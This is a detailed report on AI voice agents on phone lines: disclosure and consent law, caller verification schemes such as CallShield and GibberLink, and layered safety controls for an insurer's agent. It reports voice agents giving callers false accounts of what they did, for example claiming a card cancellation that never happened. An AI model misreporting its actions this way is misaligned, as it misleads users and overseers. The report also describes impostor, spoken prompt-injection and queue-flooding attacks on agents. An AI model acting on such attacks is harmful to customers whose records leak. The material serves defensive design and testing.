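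### US rules on AI voices

On 8 February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main US robocall law. The vote was unanimous, according to Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*. The law still allows robocalls with AI-generated voices if the person called has agreed in advance, although Swenson (2024), in *FCC bans AI-generated robocalls*, wrote that the FCC had outlawed them. Federal courts may read the law differently, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that they don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations in private lawsuits.

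Under an older FCC rule, a message in an artificial voice must begin by stating which business or person is responsible for the call, even if the recipient has consented to it. The clinic's agent therefore has to name the clinic, but no federal rule requires it to say that it is a machine.

In August 2024, the FCC proposed to change this by requiring callers to mention AI when they asked for consent and again at the start of each call. The proposal would have exempted people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an AI voice to make their own calls.

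Political consultants objected that a label on every AI-generated call would hamper efforts to raise turnout, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* (2024). The American Association of Political Consultants' *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on First AI-Generated Robocall & Text Rules* (2024), a letter to the FCC, argues that the proposal threatened protected speech and failed to address deceptive calls. The second argument is partly right, since a fraudster who already breaks the law would also skip the announcement. But an announcement would still help a call centre that wants to send AI callers that identify themselves to a separate line. The proposal doesn't appear to have become a rule by early December 2026.

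### State and European rules

Some US states have gone further. California requires a live person to introduce an automated call that plays a recording, and since January 2025 that person has also had to say if the recording uses an AI-generated voice. This rule fits poorly with voice agents that compose their replies instead of playing a recording. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must disclose this if the consumer clearly asks. Maine requires disclosure when a chatbot, including one that speaks, could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont passed laws in 2026 that require disclosure in certain AI-generated campaign messages, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

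The European Union has a broader rule. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies whose AI systems deal directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. People must be told by the first interaction, unless the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The rule exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, and a scam decoy like Apate's would probably need that exemption in Europe.

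This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, left that date unchanged. It did delay Article 50's separate requirement that companies mark synthetic audio in a form software can detect. Companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The marking duty could help software that answers the phone, which could look for the mark instead of judging the voice. But the mark may not survive a phone call. *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) lists four existing systems for hiding marks in audio, all designed for sound sampled at least 12,000 times a second, while a traditional phone line carries 8,000 samples a second.

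### A request to drop consent for political calls

On 31 August 2026, the conservative advocacy group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use AI or recorded voices on cellphones without prior consent. On 4 September, the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited comments, with a final deadline of 19 October, about two weeks before the midterm elections.

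The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) explains that the exemption would cover noncommercial political calls from any group, not only Club for Growth. Each caller could phone a line up to three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep a do-not-call list. These conditions already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines. They don't require callers to say that the voice is artificial. The limit applies to each caller separately, so 20 groups could make a total of 60 calls to the same voter in 30 days.

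Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reports that Club for Growth argued AI calls would help groups reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. The group also compared the calls to delivery notices and bank alerts, which the FCC already exempts. The comparison is weak because a delivery notice concerns something the recipient is expecting.

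FCC commissioner Anna Gomez warned of "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" (Schenck, 2026, *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition*). The privacy group EPIC urged the FCC to deny the whole request, arguing that unwanted political calls are at least as disruptive as other unwanted calls. Some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still have applied to the calls, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that the exemption could weaken a major deterrent.

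The request seems to have stalled. EconoTimes reported on 20 October that an FCC spokesperson had told Al Jazeera the agency had no plans to move it towards an order. EPIC still treated it as undecided on 30 October. No decision appears to have followed by early December, so political callers still need consent.

### Consent and disclosure when software answers

These rules assume that a person is listening. Article 50 protects "natural persons", and Utah's duty begins when a consumer asks. If the clinic's agent tells the insurer's agent that it is a machine, no person learns this unless the insurer's agent passes it on, for example when it transfers the call to an employee. A call screener also needs to pass the disclosure on. If its transcript reads "Northside Clinic, about your appointment" without mentioning that the caller is a machine, the phone's owner may pick up expecting a person.

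Consent is harder to convey through software because US law requires it before the call. A screener can't supply it by answering and telling the caller to go ahead, since the caller has already complied with the rule or broken it by placing the call.

The consent rule for cellphones may not apply to an insurer's phone line. If it does, then under the FCC's 1992 reading, people who knowingly give out their number have in effect invited calls to it, "absent instructions to the contrary". An insurer that publishes a number for clinics seems to invite their calls, but a notice like Molina's or Fidelis Care's seems to count as instructions to the contrary. An agent that calls despite such a notice can't treat the insurer's software answering as consent.

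An FCC draft (2026) for its 30 September meeting would let callers designate a single way for people to revoke consent to be called. If a caller chose a keypress, a screener's spoken request not to call its owner again might have no legal effect. The owner would need software that recognises and selects the menu option.

### GibberLink

In GibberLink, a well-known demonstration, two AI agents tell each other what they are. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built it in February 2025 at a hackathon run by ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. One agent phones a hotel about a wedding and says that it is an AI calling for Starkov. The hotel's agent replies that it is an AI too and suggests a more efficient way to talk. Both then switch from English to rapid electronic chirps.

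Each agent's language model still writes its reply as text, but an open-source program called ggwave converts the text into chirps instead of speech, and the other agent's copy converts them back. This isn't much faster than talking, since ggwave sends 8 to 16 characters of plain English a second and a person speaking 150 words a minute gets through about 15. But the agents don't have to produce or recognise speech, and they avoid mishearing. Because ggwave has built-in error correction, a member number should arrive intact or not at all.

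The demonstration used two devices in the same room. An ordinary phone call would lose some of ggwave's standard audible tones, because they extend to about 6,400 Hz and the line carries nothing above 3,400 Hz. A version for the phone would need lower tones.

GibberLink doesn't authenticate callers. Anyone can download ggwave, so a caller that produces the right tones has proved only that it runs the program. A fraudster's agent could introduce itself in the same words and make the same switch. In the demonstration, the hotel's agent had no evidence that Starkov had sent the caller, either before or after the switch to tones. The decoded text also goes into the language model like any other input, so it could carry a prompt injection. An operator would have to save that text, because an employee who listened to the recording would hear only chirps.

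### Verified names and registered numbers

A company's name could arrive with the call, before either agent speaks. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, adopted for comment on 28 October 2025, proposes that when the receiving phone company tells a customer that a number passed the signature check at level A, it must also send a verified name for the phone to display.

The caller names that phones display today are less reliable. The receiving phone company usually looks the number up in a database of subscriber names, a system that dates from the 1980s. Companies in the industry have told the FCC that these databases are often inaccurate and that some callers put misleading names in them. The tick that some phones show beside a number means the signature passed, not that anyone checked the name. Depending on the phone, the tick may appear while the call is ringing, only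 later in the call log, or never.

Under the proposal, the provider that places the call would have to verify the name before sending it. One way to send it is Rich Call Data, an extension of STIR/SHAKEN that lets the provider sign more information, such as a name, a logo and the reason for the call. The clinic's call could then arrive labelled with the clinic's name and "insurance question".

The plan would help least when the clinic hires a vendor to make its calls, because those calls often qualify only for level B, and the proposed duty to send a name applies only to level A calls. Even at level A, the provider may know only its direct customer, which could be a reseller.

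It is also unclear how much the proposal would help software that answers calls. The FCC wrote it for people looking at a handset, though it defines "handset" as any equipment the called party uses to receive the call. An insurer's AI agent could use a caller's verified name only if the phone company passed the name on and the insurer's software read it. The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026.

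Companies can already do something similar by agreement. A vendor calls from a fixed set of numbers registered with the insurer, and the insurer keeps a list, like the one in Kansas, of the clinics each vendor works for. A signed call from a registered number is then decent evidence that the vendor is calling, and the list shows that the vendor has a contract with the clinic.

If the vendor uses the same number for 300 clinics, the insurer still has to rely on the agent's claim about which clinic it is acting for. A separate number for each clinic would help the insurer identify the clinic. It would also limit the damage from a mistake in the vendor's software, because the insurer's code could block requests about one clinic's patients that come from another clinic's number.

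### CallShield

CallShield, which Rabhi and colleagues published in January 2026, verifies the caller through the call's audio. It doesn't need phone companies to cooperate, so it would still work over an old link that drops signatures. Both ends need the CallShield software and a secret key agreed on beforehand, for example when a customer opened a bank account.

The software hides data in speech by making small changes to the sound. It divides the speech into slices of 40 milliseconds and hides one bit, a 0 or a 1, in each. That gives 25 bits a second. A neural network makes the changes, and another one at the far end reads them. If the clinic and the insurer used CallShield, the call would go like this:

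1. The clinic's software hides a short fixed signal in its agent's speech to show that it wants to authenticate.
2. The insurer's software hides a challenge in its own agent's speech. The challenge has 128 bits, half of them random and half identifying this session.
3. The clinic's software combines the challenge with the secret key in a standard calculation called an HMAC and sends back a 128-bit result. Nobody without the key can realistically produce the right result.
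4. The insurer's software does the same calculation. If the results match, it sends a fixed signal to confirm.

The challenge is new each time, so a fraudster can't pass by replaying an old call. A perfect copy of the usual voice wouldn't help either, because the check doesn't depend on how the caller sounds.

The phone line damages some of the hidden bits, so CallShield adds spare ones. It expands each 128-bit message to 511 bits, which lets the receiver correct up to 55 errors. At its normal strength, CallShield read 92% of bits correctly on clean sound, or about 41 errors in 511. When a filter removed both high and low frequencies from a fifth of the sound, accuracy fell to 89.8%, or about 52 errors. That is very close to the 55-error limit, and errors tend to come in bunches, so many messages will exceed it.

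If a message fails, the software resends it with a stronger, slightly more audible signal. The table gives the share of runs in which all four steps succeeded. In the filtered runs, the filter affected 20% of each message.

| Sound | First attempt | With up to two retries |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 99.2% |
| High frequencies filtered out | 70.0% | 98.2% |
| High and low frequencies filtered out | 62.2% | 95.0% |

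The exchange took 63 seconds on average and 106 at worst. At 25 bits a second, 46 of those seconds are unavoidable, because the four messages total 1,144 bits, including their spare bits and a 15-bit pattern that marks the start of each. People can talk normally during the exchange, but the insurer's agent shouldn't reveal anything about a patient until it is complete. By comparison, typical calls in the card-service test described earlier lasted one to two and a half minutes.

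Rabhi and colleagues took their measurements in a simulation, adding delays, noise, echo, filtering and volume changes to recorded phone conversations between people. They didn't list a phone codec among the distortions or report a test on a live call. First attempts often failed during silence, which could be a problem for voice agents. The challenge alone needs about 21 seconds of sound from the insurer's agent, but an agent that says "One moment, please" and then waits for a database gives the software little speech to hide it in.

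Two machines wouldn't need to hide the data. Without the spare bits, the four messages total 34 bytes, which tones at GibberLink's speed could carry in two to four seconds, plus time for any error correction the line required. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a phone call.

No impostor without the key got through, but this follows mainly from the HMAC and is little evidence of how well companies would protect their keys. Anyone who stole the clinic's key could pass as the clinic. The insurer holds the same key, so a successful check wouldn't prove to an outsider that the clinic had called. The number of keys also grows quickly. If 10,000 clinics each dealt with 20 insurers, they would need 200,000 keys.

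CallShield checks only the caller. The clinic's agent couldn't verify who had answered unless the two sides repeated the exchange in the other direction, which would take another minute. A successful check also shows only that the clinic's software is on the line, not whether the clinic has a legitimate reason to ask about this patient.

### Permission to act for someone

Even if the insurer verified the clinic's identity, it might still not know who had approved the request. On the invented call, the clinic's approval matters more than the patient's, because HIPAA generally lets an insurer share information with a clinic for treatment or payment without the patient's signature. The insurer needs to know whether the clinic told its vendor's agent to ask about this scan. When a customer's personal agent phones a company to close an account, the company needs to know what the customer agreed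 to.

A useful permission would name the person or clinic giving it, the agent receiving it, the company it is meant for, the task and an expiry time. The issuer would sign it so that nobody could alter it. The agent would also have to prove, perhaps with its own key, that it was the one named. Otherwise, anyone who copied the permission could use it.

Software already exchanges permissions like this over the internet. The OAuth standard lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Since 2020, it has included a format for identifying both the person who gave the authority and the program using it. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a project to apply such standards to AI agents. The project mainly covers agents inside companies' computer systems, where both sides have a data connection.

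A phone call can carry much less data. A signed permission might take up 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits, which would take almost 11 minutes to send at CallShield's speed with the same proportion of spare bits. The agent would do better to give a short reference, which the insurer's software could use to fetch the permission from the clinic's server. That solves the size problem but requires a data connection between the two companies, and if they have one, the agent may not need to phone.

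The INVITE could also carry the permission. Daniel Hardman's proposed Verifiable Voice Protocol would attach signed evidence about the calling organisation, including proof that it had allowed someone else to call on its behalf. The answering side could also send back evidence, which STIR/SHAKEN doesn't provide for. The protocol is not an approved standard but an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the internet's standards body. Delegate certificates are part of a finished standard, but they cover only the right to use a phone number.

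No adopted telephone standard appears to let an agent prove that a particular person authorised a particular request. Until one does, a company can ask the customer to approve the request outside the call, as a bank might in its app. This works whatever the agent says about itself, but it requires the customer to be available, which they may have used an agent to avoid.

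## What safety properties does a voice agent need on an open phone line?

Until callers can prove whom they act for, the insurer's agent will have to talk to some it can't identify, and it has to stay safe on those calls too. A safety property states what the agent does, or never does, on every call. One bad test call can disprove it, whereas "secure" is too vague to test. Passing is weaker evidence, because an agent that gets through 300 test calls without a failure could still fail about 1% of the time (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), or about 100 times a day on a line that takes 10,000 calls a day.

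| Property | Failure it prevents | Test | Evidence for the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller's words never grant authority | An impostor talks the agent round | Repeat a call with an added claim to be staff, and compare what the agent does | Good for false identities, poor for skipped procedures |
| Code controls access to records | The model reveals a record or waives the check | Run every account tool without a verified caller | Strong |
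| A call reaches only the records and actions it needs | One successful check opens every account | Verify one patient, then request another's record | Limited |
| Risky changes need approval outside the call | An impostor says "yes" when the agent asks | Say "yes" to everything and see what changes | Sound reasoning, but no measurements on calls |
| Every call has limits on time, turns and spending | Loops and deliberate time-wasting | Connect two agents that never hang up | Simple mechanism, few published tests |
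| The agent reports only what its tools confirm | The caller leaves with a false result | Make a tool fail and listen to the agent's account | Strong for the problem, thin for the cure |
| The agent discloses that it is a machine | A caller mistakes it for a person | Check every opening, and ask it directly | Little bearing on fraud |
| A caller can reach a person | The agent traps someone it can't understand | Ask before verification and after a lockout | Thin |
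| The company logs calls but limits what it keeps | Nobody can explain a mistake, or the log itself leaks | Reconstruct one change, then search the log for security answers | Thin |

### Authority and access

A model can't guarantee the first property by itself. The card-service agents resisted most false claims of identity but often let hurried callers skip a step. A program outside the model should therefore store the caller's verification status, and only the verification tool should be able to change it. This rule will inconvenience some honest callers. For example, a clinic manager whose details are out of date may have a good reason to ask for help, but the agent must still transfer the call to an employee.

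Code should control access to the records for the same reason. Query-only access stopped every attempt to bypass the identity check in the bank test by Li and colleagues, and the verification gate held in 99.0% of graded calls on the simulated utility line. A company can test this without a conversation by running each account tool before anyone has passed the identity check.

Withholding the record also prevents smaller leaks, because a model can't read out an address that no tool has given it. In the card-service test, the model could see the customer's record before verification, and agents passed only 11 of the 33 calls in which an unverified caller probed for a name or address, according to Meyer and colleagues. The drawback of withholding the record is that a patient whose name is misspelled in the insurer's database can't get through, even if they explain the error.

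The utility line also had a good way to limit what each call could reach. After verification, its tools took the account from the verified session, not from the model, so a misheard digit or a persuasive caller couldn't move the call to someone else's account. The loan system behind the tools also rejected repayments with a future date, so a promise to pay next week couldn't be recorded as a payment made that day. Meyer and colleagues list this error among the mistakes an agent must avoid.

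For the insurer, the equivalent would be a session that gives access to one patient's coverage and nothing else. A line that only answers eligibility questions doesn't need a tool for changing bank details. Limiting each session to one patient would take more time, because a clinic asking about ten patients would have to pass ten checks.

Security engineers call this principle least privilege. Official guidance on applying it to agents is still at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) covers authorization and prompt injection but sets no requirements for phone agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that one of the NIST paper's questions is whether an agent's permissions should adapt in real time with its circumstances. Such changes would be dangerous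 on an open phone line if the caller's words could cause them. It would be safer to let permissions shrink freely during a call and grow only after a successful check.

### Approval outside the call

Spoken confirmation helps catch mistakes, but it doesn't stop impostors, who will confirm anything the agent reads back. The utility's agents had to quote a payment plan before creating it and read an email address aloud before switching a customer to paperless billing.

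For risky changes, the code should hold the request as pending and send the exact details to the customer's app, the clinic's portal or another contact that the company already had. This second channel adds no protection if a caller can change the phone number on file and then receive the approval code at the new number.

This control causes delays and excludes people who can't use the other channel. People who get many requests may start approving them without reading. An insurer would probably reserve the control for payments, contact details and changes that are hard to reverse. No published test of voice agents appears to have measured how much fraud this control prevents.

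### Which limits do platforms switch on?

Voice platforms differ even on maximum call length, the simplest control. Pinecall's *Session Limits* gives the same ten-minute default as Vapi and adds a cut-off after the user is silent for 60 seconds, with ten more seconds for the agent to prompt them.

Other companies leave more to the operator. Speechify's *Set a per-agent maximum call duration* describes an optional cap. Ringover's *How to customize your AIRO Agent advanced settings* describes limits from one minute to one hour and a silence cut-off that operators can turn off. Synthflow's limit is also optional, and its slider stops at 30 minutes. For longer calls, its *Call configuration* page advises leaving the limit off and relying on the agent's own logic for ending calls "or other guardrails". An agent stuck in a loop with another agent may be unable to use that logic, so the operator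 would need a backstop such as the phone company's limit.

A time limit also caps the cost of one call. At the earlier estimate of 10.4 to 15.1 cents a minute, a ten-minute call costs the insurer at most about $1.51. But 5,000 such calls would cost $5,200 to $7,550, so the insurer also needs a budget for the whole line. An attacker could use up that budget to shut the line, so when the money runs out, the insurer should switch callers to an ordinary phone menu instead of hanging up on them.

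A platform can supply a timer, which works the same way for every customer, but not a finished verification gate, because it doesn't know whose records a caller may hear or which changes a particular insurer considers risky. The operator has to build those controls, which protect more than the timer does.

### What the agent tells the caller

In the card-service test, Meyer and colleagues found 27 cases in which an agent's account didn't match its actions, involving ten of the eleven agents. In 14 of these cases, the agent claimed something that no tool result supported. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered another, but it had only placed the order. The count of 27 is a minimum because the researchers included only mismatches mentioned in the grader's explanations. On the utility line, more than half of the calls that satisfied the caller had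 failed.

The obvious fix is to have code write the agent's confirmation from the database's result, including any reference number. The caller would have to wait for the tool to finish, and the reply might sound stiff. In a cascade, software could also block a claim of success before the synthesiser speaks it, but this is harder with a speech-to-speech model.

Disclosure is easier to guarantee. The phone system can play a fixed sentence before the model speaks, so the model can't leave it out. The sentence adds a few seconds to the call, and some callers will hang up or ask for a person. Clear wording matters more if the operator has made the agent sound like someone in an office. Synthflow, for example, offers background noise to make calls feel "less sterile".

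### Reaching a person

On the utility line, callers could still get a transfer after three failed identity checks had locked the account tools. This is sensible because the agent may have misheard an honest caller three times. But the employee must also be told that the caller is unverified, because otherwise a caller could get around the check by failing it.

Attackers can also fill the queue for human staff. Twilio's *Voice limitations and edge cases* states that a queue holds 100 callers by default and 5,000 at most, and that Twilio rejects further calls when it is full. A hundred voice agents that stay on the line could therefore block a default queue. If ten employees took six minutes per call, they would need an hour to clear it.

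The insurer could reserve some places for verified callers and offer to call the others back on the number it has on file. That would protect most clinics, but people the agent can't understand would end up in the same slow queue as the bots. Limiting transfers per account wouldn't help much either, because the agent doesn't yet know which account an unverified caller has a right to discuss.

### What a recording keeps

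After a disputed call, the insurer needs to know what the model received, which tools it used and what they returned. A transcript alone isn't enough, especially with a speech-to-speech model. Even detailed logs contain mistakes. Meyer and colleagues audited their own records and found missing tool results and events in the wrong order. They used the database's ledger as a further check.

More complete logs also contain more private data. A recording of the clinic's call would include the patient's name, birth date and planned scan. Removing such details from a transcript doesn't make the recording anonymous if a patient was speaking. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), a collection of recordings for testing speech recognition, uses invented account numbers but warns that speakers can still be identified by their voices.

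One reasonable compromise is to delete the audio early, keep the record of tool calls for longer, and store only whether a security answer matched. But if a customer complains after the audio is deleted, nobody can check what the agent misheard. The company has to weigh this when choosing a deletion date, and limit who can listen to the audio until then.

### Noise, accents and interruptions

The most detailed evidence on difficult audio comes from τ-Voice, which Ray and colleagues published in March 2026. It reused 114 retail, 114 telecoms and 50 airline customer-service tasks from an existing text benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote the caller's lines and a synthetic voice spoke them. The caller and agent exchanged audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so each could talk over the other. To pass, the agent had to leave the database in the correct final state and give the caller the information the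 task required.

All the calls used the G.711 telephone codec. In the clean version, callers had American accents and waited their turn. The realistic version added background noise, lost and muffled sound, and a range of accents. Its callers also interrupted, coughed, murmured "mm-hmm" and spoke to other people in the room. For the retail tasks, the researchers also tested each kind of difficulty separately.

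| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Realistic (all three) | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered success rates the most on average, but xAI's rate fell by 18 percentage points and Google's by one. Small differences in the table may be chance, since four points is only about five of the 114 tasks. The drop from clean to realistic audio is more reliable. It was statistically significant for all three systems when the researchers ran both conditions twice. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the results may not reflect how the systems handle real speakers.

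Two reviewers then examined 91 failed calls, all on tasks that text models could do or that most of the voice systems could do with clean audio. The main problem was identifying the caller. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and a failed identity check blocked the rest of the task. In realistic conditions, some agents stopped responding after several failures.

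The agents also struggled to tell which sounds to act on. OpenAI's system correctly ignored only 6% of murmurs, coughs and remarks to other people, compared with 54% for Google's and 57% for xAI's. Responding to these sounds is a safety problem if the agent has just asked for permission to make a change.

Newer models do much better. Ray and colleagues later reported that the best score had risen from 30% for an OpenAI model of August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model of April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* puts the current leader, Phonic 1, at 79.9%, close to the 85% GPT-5 achieved in text. It lists GPT-Live at up to 74.5%, based on one trial. What appears to be the same xAI model gets only 52.1% on this leaderboard, so scores also vary with the tester. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* says that results from the newer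 τ-Voice 2.0 aren't comparable with those from the original.

A high average still doesn't show that an agent is dependable. In their own simulated calls, Bogavelli and colleagues compared the share of tasks a system completed at least once in several tries with the share it completed every time. For the median system, the gap on accuracy was 44 percentage points. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that real accents, emotion and noise expose speech-recognition failures that don't appear in tests on clean speech.

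Safety tests need realistic audio to show whether honest callers can pass verification and whether the agent acts on speech that nobody addressed to it. On clean recordings, a very strict identity check can seem to reject almost no honest callers. Noise can't bypass verification, because code enforces it.

### Who gets locked out?

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested only the step of collecting an exact detail, such as a name, a code or a medication. A text agent got all 200 tasks right. Four voice set-ups got the detail right under all three audio conditions (ordinary, noisy, and full of interruptions) in only 14 to 41% of tasks. Dates were the easiest, at 60%, followed by phone numbers at 47%, people's names at 30%, codes at 25% and medications at 2%.

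The researchers then told the agents to follow a fixed routine of spelling, reading back, correcting and confirming. This raised the range to 37–54% and added 21 to 28 seconds to a call. If each of the clinic's ten patients required one extra such detail, the routine would add about four minutes, a large part of a ten-minute limit.

Reading a wrong detail back to the caller often doesn't get it corrected. When the agents chose their own approach, they corrected only 24 to 37% of the errors they tried to verify, even though the simulated caller always spelled accurately and pointed out mistakes. Jain and Kumar note in *Entity Exchange in the Wild* that such errors can cause failed verification and wrong database updates.

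Identity checks usually need several details, which makes errors more likely. In calls with three details, the agents got all three right 53% of the time. If each attempt succeeded at that rate and an insurer locked accounts after three failures, about 10% of honest callers would be locked out. The true share could be higher, because an agent that mishears a name once may well mishear it again in the same voice.

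Checking each detail as it arrives, and asking again after an error, raised success from 64% to 82% in a related test. But it would also show an impostor which stolen detail is wrong. The insurer can safely get part of the benefit by checking only whether an answer has a valid format. Bank account numbers in many countries include two check digits that catch about 99% of random errors. With similar digits in a member number, the software could detect most mishearings without revealing whether the account exists. A caller could also enter the number on a keypad to avoid speech recognition. Neither method helps with names, so some honest callers will still need an employee.

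### The clinic's call, with every control in place

Suppose the insurer has built all nine properties into its system. It receives three calls, all from voice agents that give the clinic's name. The first comes from the clinic and has the right details. The second also comes from the clinic, but the clinic's records contain a wrong digit in the patient's member number and an old bank account. The third comes from a fraudster who has stolen a patient's details and wants the insurer to send the clinic's payments elsewhere.

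| Step | Genuine call | Mistaken call | Hostile call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer answers | A fixed message discloses the machine | The same message plays | The same message plays; a spoofed clinic number opens no records |
| Identity check | The code opens one patient's coverage | The check digits fail, and the agent asks again or offers a person | The stolen details match, so the check succeeds |
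| Question about the scan | The tool returns the answer | The agent answers only after the clinic corrects the number | The fraudster learns about this patient's scan but can't open other records |
| Request to change the bank account | The change waits until the clinic approves it in the portal | The clinic notices the old account and rejects the change | The real clinic receives the request and rejects it |
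| End of the call | The agent reads out a reference number from the database | The agent reports that the change is still pending | Time and turn limits end any attempt to keep arguing |
| Afterwards | The clinic checks the reference number | The log shows which digit was wrong | The log helps the insurer find similar calls |

The fraudster still gets something, because the identity check can't tell whether a caller who gives a patient's details is from the clinic or has stolen them. A secret key like CallShield's would fix this, but clinics without one would have to use another route. If the fraudster tries a spoken prompt injection instead, the model may follow it, but the tools still won't open another patient's record or approve the bank change. Software that separates overlapping voices wouldn't help against a lone caller.

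The clinic's agent needs similar protection, because nothing on the line proves that the insurer answered. It should take the insurer's number from the clinic's own records and have access only to this patient's details during the call, so that a fraudster who has diverted the line can't get any other patient's details.

Layers like these are strongest when they fail for different reasons. If the identity check and the portal approval would each stop 90% of impostors, and their failures were independent, only 1% would get past both. But someone who had stolen the clinic's portal password could defeat both, by looking up patients' details to pass the identity check and then approving the bank change. For payments, the insurer should therefore require approval from a second person at the clinic, using a separate login.
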